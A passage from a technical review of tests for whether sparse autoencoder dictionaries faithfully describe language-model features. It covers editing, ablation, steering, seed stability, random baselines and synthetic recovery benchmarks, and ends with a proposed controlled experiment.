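The other fault is over-splitting. The order of the names has only two values, but SAEs often spread it over ten or more latents, each active on a small group of prompts with nothing obvious in common. These latents were more alike across seeds and training sets than expected by chance, so overfitting doesn't fully explain them.

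### Whether the supervised dictionary is itself faithful

Each supervised feature matches its description perfectly by definition, so its interpretability score is no evidence of faithfulness. The editing test is much better evidence because it compares the edited activation with the model's own activation on a changed prompt. It would expose the faulty star-rating vector. Using that vector to change a favourable review from five stars to no rating turns the activation (1, 1, 0) into (0.1, 0, 0), so the model answers "negative". A real review with the same wording and no rating gives (1, 0, 0), and the model still answers "positive".

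Makelov and colleagues also broke the heads' attention scores into interactions between pairs of features. Most interactions were close to zero, and the rest were the ones expected from the known circuit. This supports pathway faithfulness as well as descriptive faithfulness.

The labels are still based on an assumption about which attributes are right. Makelov and colleagues took their attributes from the earlier circuit analysis. Their tests could have ruled out a bad choice of attributes, but they can't show that a good choice is the only one. A richer set of attributes produced features that closely approximated the original ones in another form. The supervised dictionary therefore seems faithful on these templated prompts, given what researchers already knew about the circuit. ClassifSAE has much weaker labels because it uses one answer per text instead of several independently varied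 properties of the input.

### Predicted effects and steering

A description can also predict the effect of an ablation. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used a latent's decoder direction and the model's output weights to predict which tokens the latent promotes. They then zeroed latents whose predicted tokens formed a coherent set in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. As a control, they removed a latent of matching size that was active at the same position but whose predicted tokens did not form a coherent set.

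The predicted token's logit changed more than in the control in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 in the control. This confirms descriptions of what a latent writes, but not of when it is active. The star-rating latent would pass this test, since its decoder direction correctly predicts a push toward "positive".

Steering, which adds a latent's direction to the activation, is a less demanding test. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs to reconstruct the activations of three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using five SAE architectures and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well descriptions of its latents predicted the latents' activity. To score steering, they had another language model judge whether the output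 expressed the concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent.

The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs therefore also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared in the densest.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its top next-token predictions. This improved steering by about 53% over the best existing selection method, but the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to about zero. Selection may explain part of the fall, because less variation remains among latents that all steer well. Even so, the study gives little reason to expect that latents with good descriptions will steer well, or the reverse. A task-supervised latent might steer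 well through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

### Agreement across seeds and inputs

If a dictionary describes variables in the model, a second training run should find the same ones. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence of descriptive faithfulness, though only indirect evidence. On GPT-2 small, SAEs trained to match the model's outputs agreed poorly across runs unless they were also trained to match activations in later layers.

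Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs that behave alike also have the same latents. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Under the looser criterion, a latent matched if its encoder and decoder weights both paired it with the same latent in the reference. The stricter criterion also required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both sets of weights. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

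| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

SAEs trained with the smaller budgets came close to the reference on reconstruction and single-latent classification, so stable behaviour did not imply reproducible latents. The looser criterion can also pair latents with quite different meanings. In one pair, the latent from the SAE trained on 5 million tokens was active on medical words, and its partner was active on mathematical notation and code. The strict percentages should be compared with the match rate between two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens, because those would also differ.

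More data can't guarantee that dictionaries will match if the loss has several equally good solutions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the dictionaries converge only under extra assumptions, including that all the best solutions contain the same features. An output loss violates this assumption in the film-review model, where a signal can go through either of two neurons. Even dictionaries trained on reconstruction may differ more in their axes than in the information they capture. According to Ghosh and colleagues, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that unstable latents carry little predictive information and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur.

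The result also depends on what counts as the same latent. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish similarity in decoder direction, in activity and in effect on the output. They prove that two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together. If all later layers are linear, then

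$$\text{causal similarity} = \text{activity similarity} \times \cos(Jd_j,\, Jd_k),$$

where *J* maps a change in the activation to a change in the output. In the film-review model, take one latent with direction (1, 0, 0) and another with direction (0, 0, 1), both active on favourable reviews. Their decoder similarity is 0, but before the final threshold, their causal similarity is 1.

Comparing directions alone could therefore exaggerate the instability of output-trained dictionaries. Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs differed in activity too, so comparing only directions can't fully explain their apparent instability. Nobody seems to have measured their causal similarity across seeds.

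Suvorikova and colleagues used activity to match latents between SAEs trained with different seeds on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a small story-writing model. Strong latents that made up half of the total squared activation accounted for 16 to 29% of the disagreement between seeds, while weak latents that made up a tenth of the total squared activation accounted for 28 to 40%. An average that gives strong latents more weight can therefore hide disagreement among weak latents, even though the weak ones may matter for a particular task.

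Latents can also be unstable within one dictionary. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the latents active on "shovel" in phrases such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60% of the noun's latents, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed the same pattern, so absorption is unlikely to be the main cause.

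Many of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers, and most of these were close to their activation threshold at the noun, not strongly suppressed. The dictionary isn't necessarily wrong, since the language model may also represent the noun differently in the longer phrase. But a latent's absence is weak evidence that the model no longer represents the concept.

A label loss can improve agreement across seeds without improving faithfulness. If every run trains the same slot to predict the star rating, every run will have a star-rating latent, whether or not the language model uses the rating.

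### New tasks and plain probes

Testing a dictionary on tasks it was not trained on shows whether the training discarded other features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) sets a demanding standard for such tests by requiring sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents to help more than an ordinary supervised probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. It found no improvement over standard methods across more than 100 datasets. Classifiers built on SAE latents also performed poorly when the test data differed from the training data. Some early results had favoured SAEs, but the advantage disappeared with better baselines.

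This is stronger evidence of usefulness than of faithfulness, because a probe can use information that the model doesn't. The paper notes that even the model's true features might help a probe only slightly. A task-supervised dictionary that merely matches a probe on its own task can predict the label, but that doesn't explain how the model works.

Transfer tests can also be misleading. A latent for star ratings learned from film reviews may work equally well on restaurant reviews even if it only tracks favourable wording, because wording and ratings are correlated there too. A useful transfer test has to break that correlation, for example with favourable reviews that give one star. It should also include unrelated tasks, which would show what a dictionary like ClassifSAE has lost.

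### Random and untrained baselines

If a random dictionary can pass a test, passing it is poor evidence that a trained dictionary's features are faithful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the trained models.

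Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. One baseline freezes the decoder directions at random values, another freezes the encoder weights, and a third lets each decoder direction move only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point. The main comparisons used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with these headline scores:

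| Test | Trained SAEs | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are only partly random, because each leaves room for learning. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when latents are active, which the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature perpendicular to that point. The results show that the additional learning in a full SAE hardly improves its test scores, but they don't show that SAEs learn nothing.

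The RAVEL result matters most for comparing losses, because RAVEL supplied much of the evidence that using the output loss throughout training produces worse latents. If a partly random SAE can match a trained one on RAVEL, a small difference in score is weak evidence about the features.

The editing test by Makelov and colleagues did distinguish trained from frozen decoders when both SAEs learned from task prompts. This may be because the test allowed only a few latents to change, which makes it hard to build the right edit from many random directions.

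A fair baseline for task-supervised dictionaries also needs scrambled labels, because a classifier may be able to learn news topics even from the activations of a randomly initialised language model. Such a model still receives the words of each text. Researchers could test ClassifSAE and AlignSAE with scrambled labels, as Deshpande did with declared tasks.

### Recovery of known features

With synthetic activations, researchers can directly check whether a dictionary has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at once. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0.

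When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version with common and rare features, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

These data are unusually crowded. Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction typically picks up interference from other active features that is almost half as large as the feature itself. The interference is only about a fifth as large in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at once. Some features are correlated, and others form hierarchies like "starts with S" and "snake".

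The best SAEs there reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the features their latents matched. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so 1 is perfect. Ordinary supervised classifiers trained on the same activations reached 0.974 on the most common features. The method that reconstructed activations best, which chooses its active latents one at a time, recovered features poorly. As features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse.

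The supervised classifiers' high score shows how much labels can help when they name the true features. A dictionary trained with a label loss would get the same help, so its score on the labelled features would show little about the rest of its features. A better test would label only some of the true features and measure how well the dictionary recovers the others.

Neither benchmark has later layers that use some features and ignore others. Both can therefore measure whether a dictionary recovers the features in an activation, but not whether the model uses them, and descriptive faithfulness requires both. Adding a fixed computation that takes only some of the features as input would make it possible to measure use, and would also make an output loss possible.

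### Tests that researchers have run on each kind of dictionary

Most of the stricter tests have used dictionaries trained only on reconstruction. The table lists the main published tests of the alternatives.

| Test | End-to-end SAEs | Task-supervised dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Pythia models and others | Seven models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B |
| Ablation | GPT-2 small and the eight models of Kaneko and colleagues | The same seven models |
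| Edits with a predicted effect | GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B | GPT-2 fine-tuned on invented biographies |
| Agreement across seeds | GPT-2 small | No known test |
| Tasks not used in training | Gemma-2-2B, through SAEBench | No known test |
| Random baselines | No known test | No known test |
| Recovery of known features | No known test | No known test |

The supervised dictionary of Makelov and colleagues is not in the table because no label loss trained it.

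### An experiment that could decide the question

Existing comparisons usually change several things along with the loss, such as the architecture, the training text or the number of live latents. A decisive experiment could use GPT-2 small, because researchers already know much of its circuit for the indirect-object task. They would first fine-tune it to classify film reviews in which the star rating is independent of the wording and only the wording determines the correct label. To confirm that the model does not use the rating, they would check that changing it alone leaves the model's answer the same. They would then freeze the model.

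The researchers would then train TopK SAEs at one middle layer, each with one of three losses: reconstruction alone, reconstruction plus an output loss, or reconstruction plus a label loss on the model's own answers. All the SAEs would be trained on the same mixture of web text and task prompts, since Makelov and colleagues' results suggest that the training text alone can make a large difference. In the training reviews, the rating would agree with the wording 95% of the time, so an SAE trained with the label loss could easily learn the wrong variable.

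TopK would give every SAE the same L0. To match the number of live latents, researchers could vary the starting size of the dictionary and compare SAEs whose live-latent counts over the same 10 million tokens differ by less than 5%. Each loss would need five seeds. Each downstream loss would also need to be tested at several loss weights, because a small weight may change nothing and a large one may ruin the reconstruction. Scrambled labels and frozen decoders would serve as controls.

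The researchers would apply the label loss to film reviews and news topics, but not to the indirect-object task or subject–verb agreement, so that those two tasks could reveal lost features. For every task, they would write down the expected effect of changing a latent before trying it, and would change at most two latents at a time. They would then compare the model's output and later activations with those from a prompt where only the intended property had changed. Reviews with favourable wording and a one-star rating would show whether a latent follows the wording or the rating.

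If the label-trained SAEs had larger ablation effects but failed on the conflicting reviews or made worse edits on the held-out tasks, supervision would have increased relevance but reduced descriptive faithfulness. If they matched the reconstruction-only SAEs on both tests, supervision at that weight would not have reduced descriptive faithfulness. For the output loss, edits that produced the right answers through the wrong later activations would show reduced pathway faithfulness, which comparing outputs could not detect.
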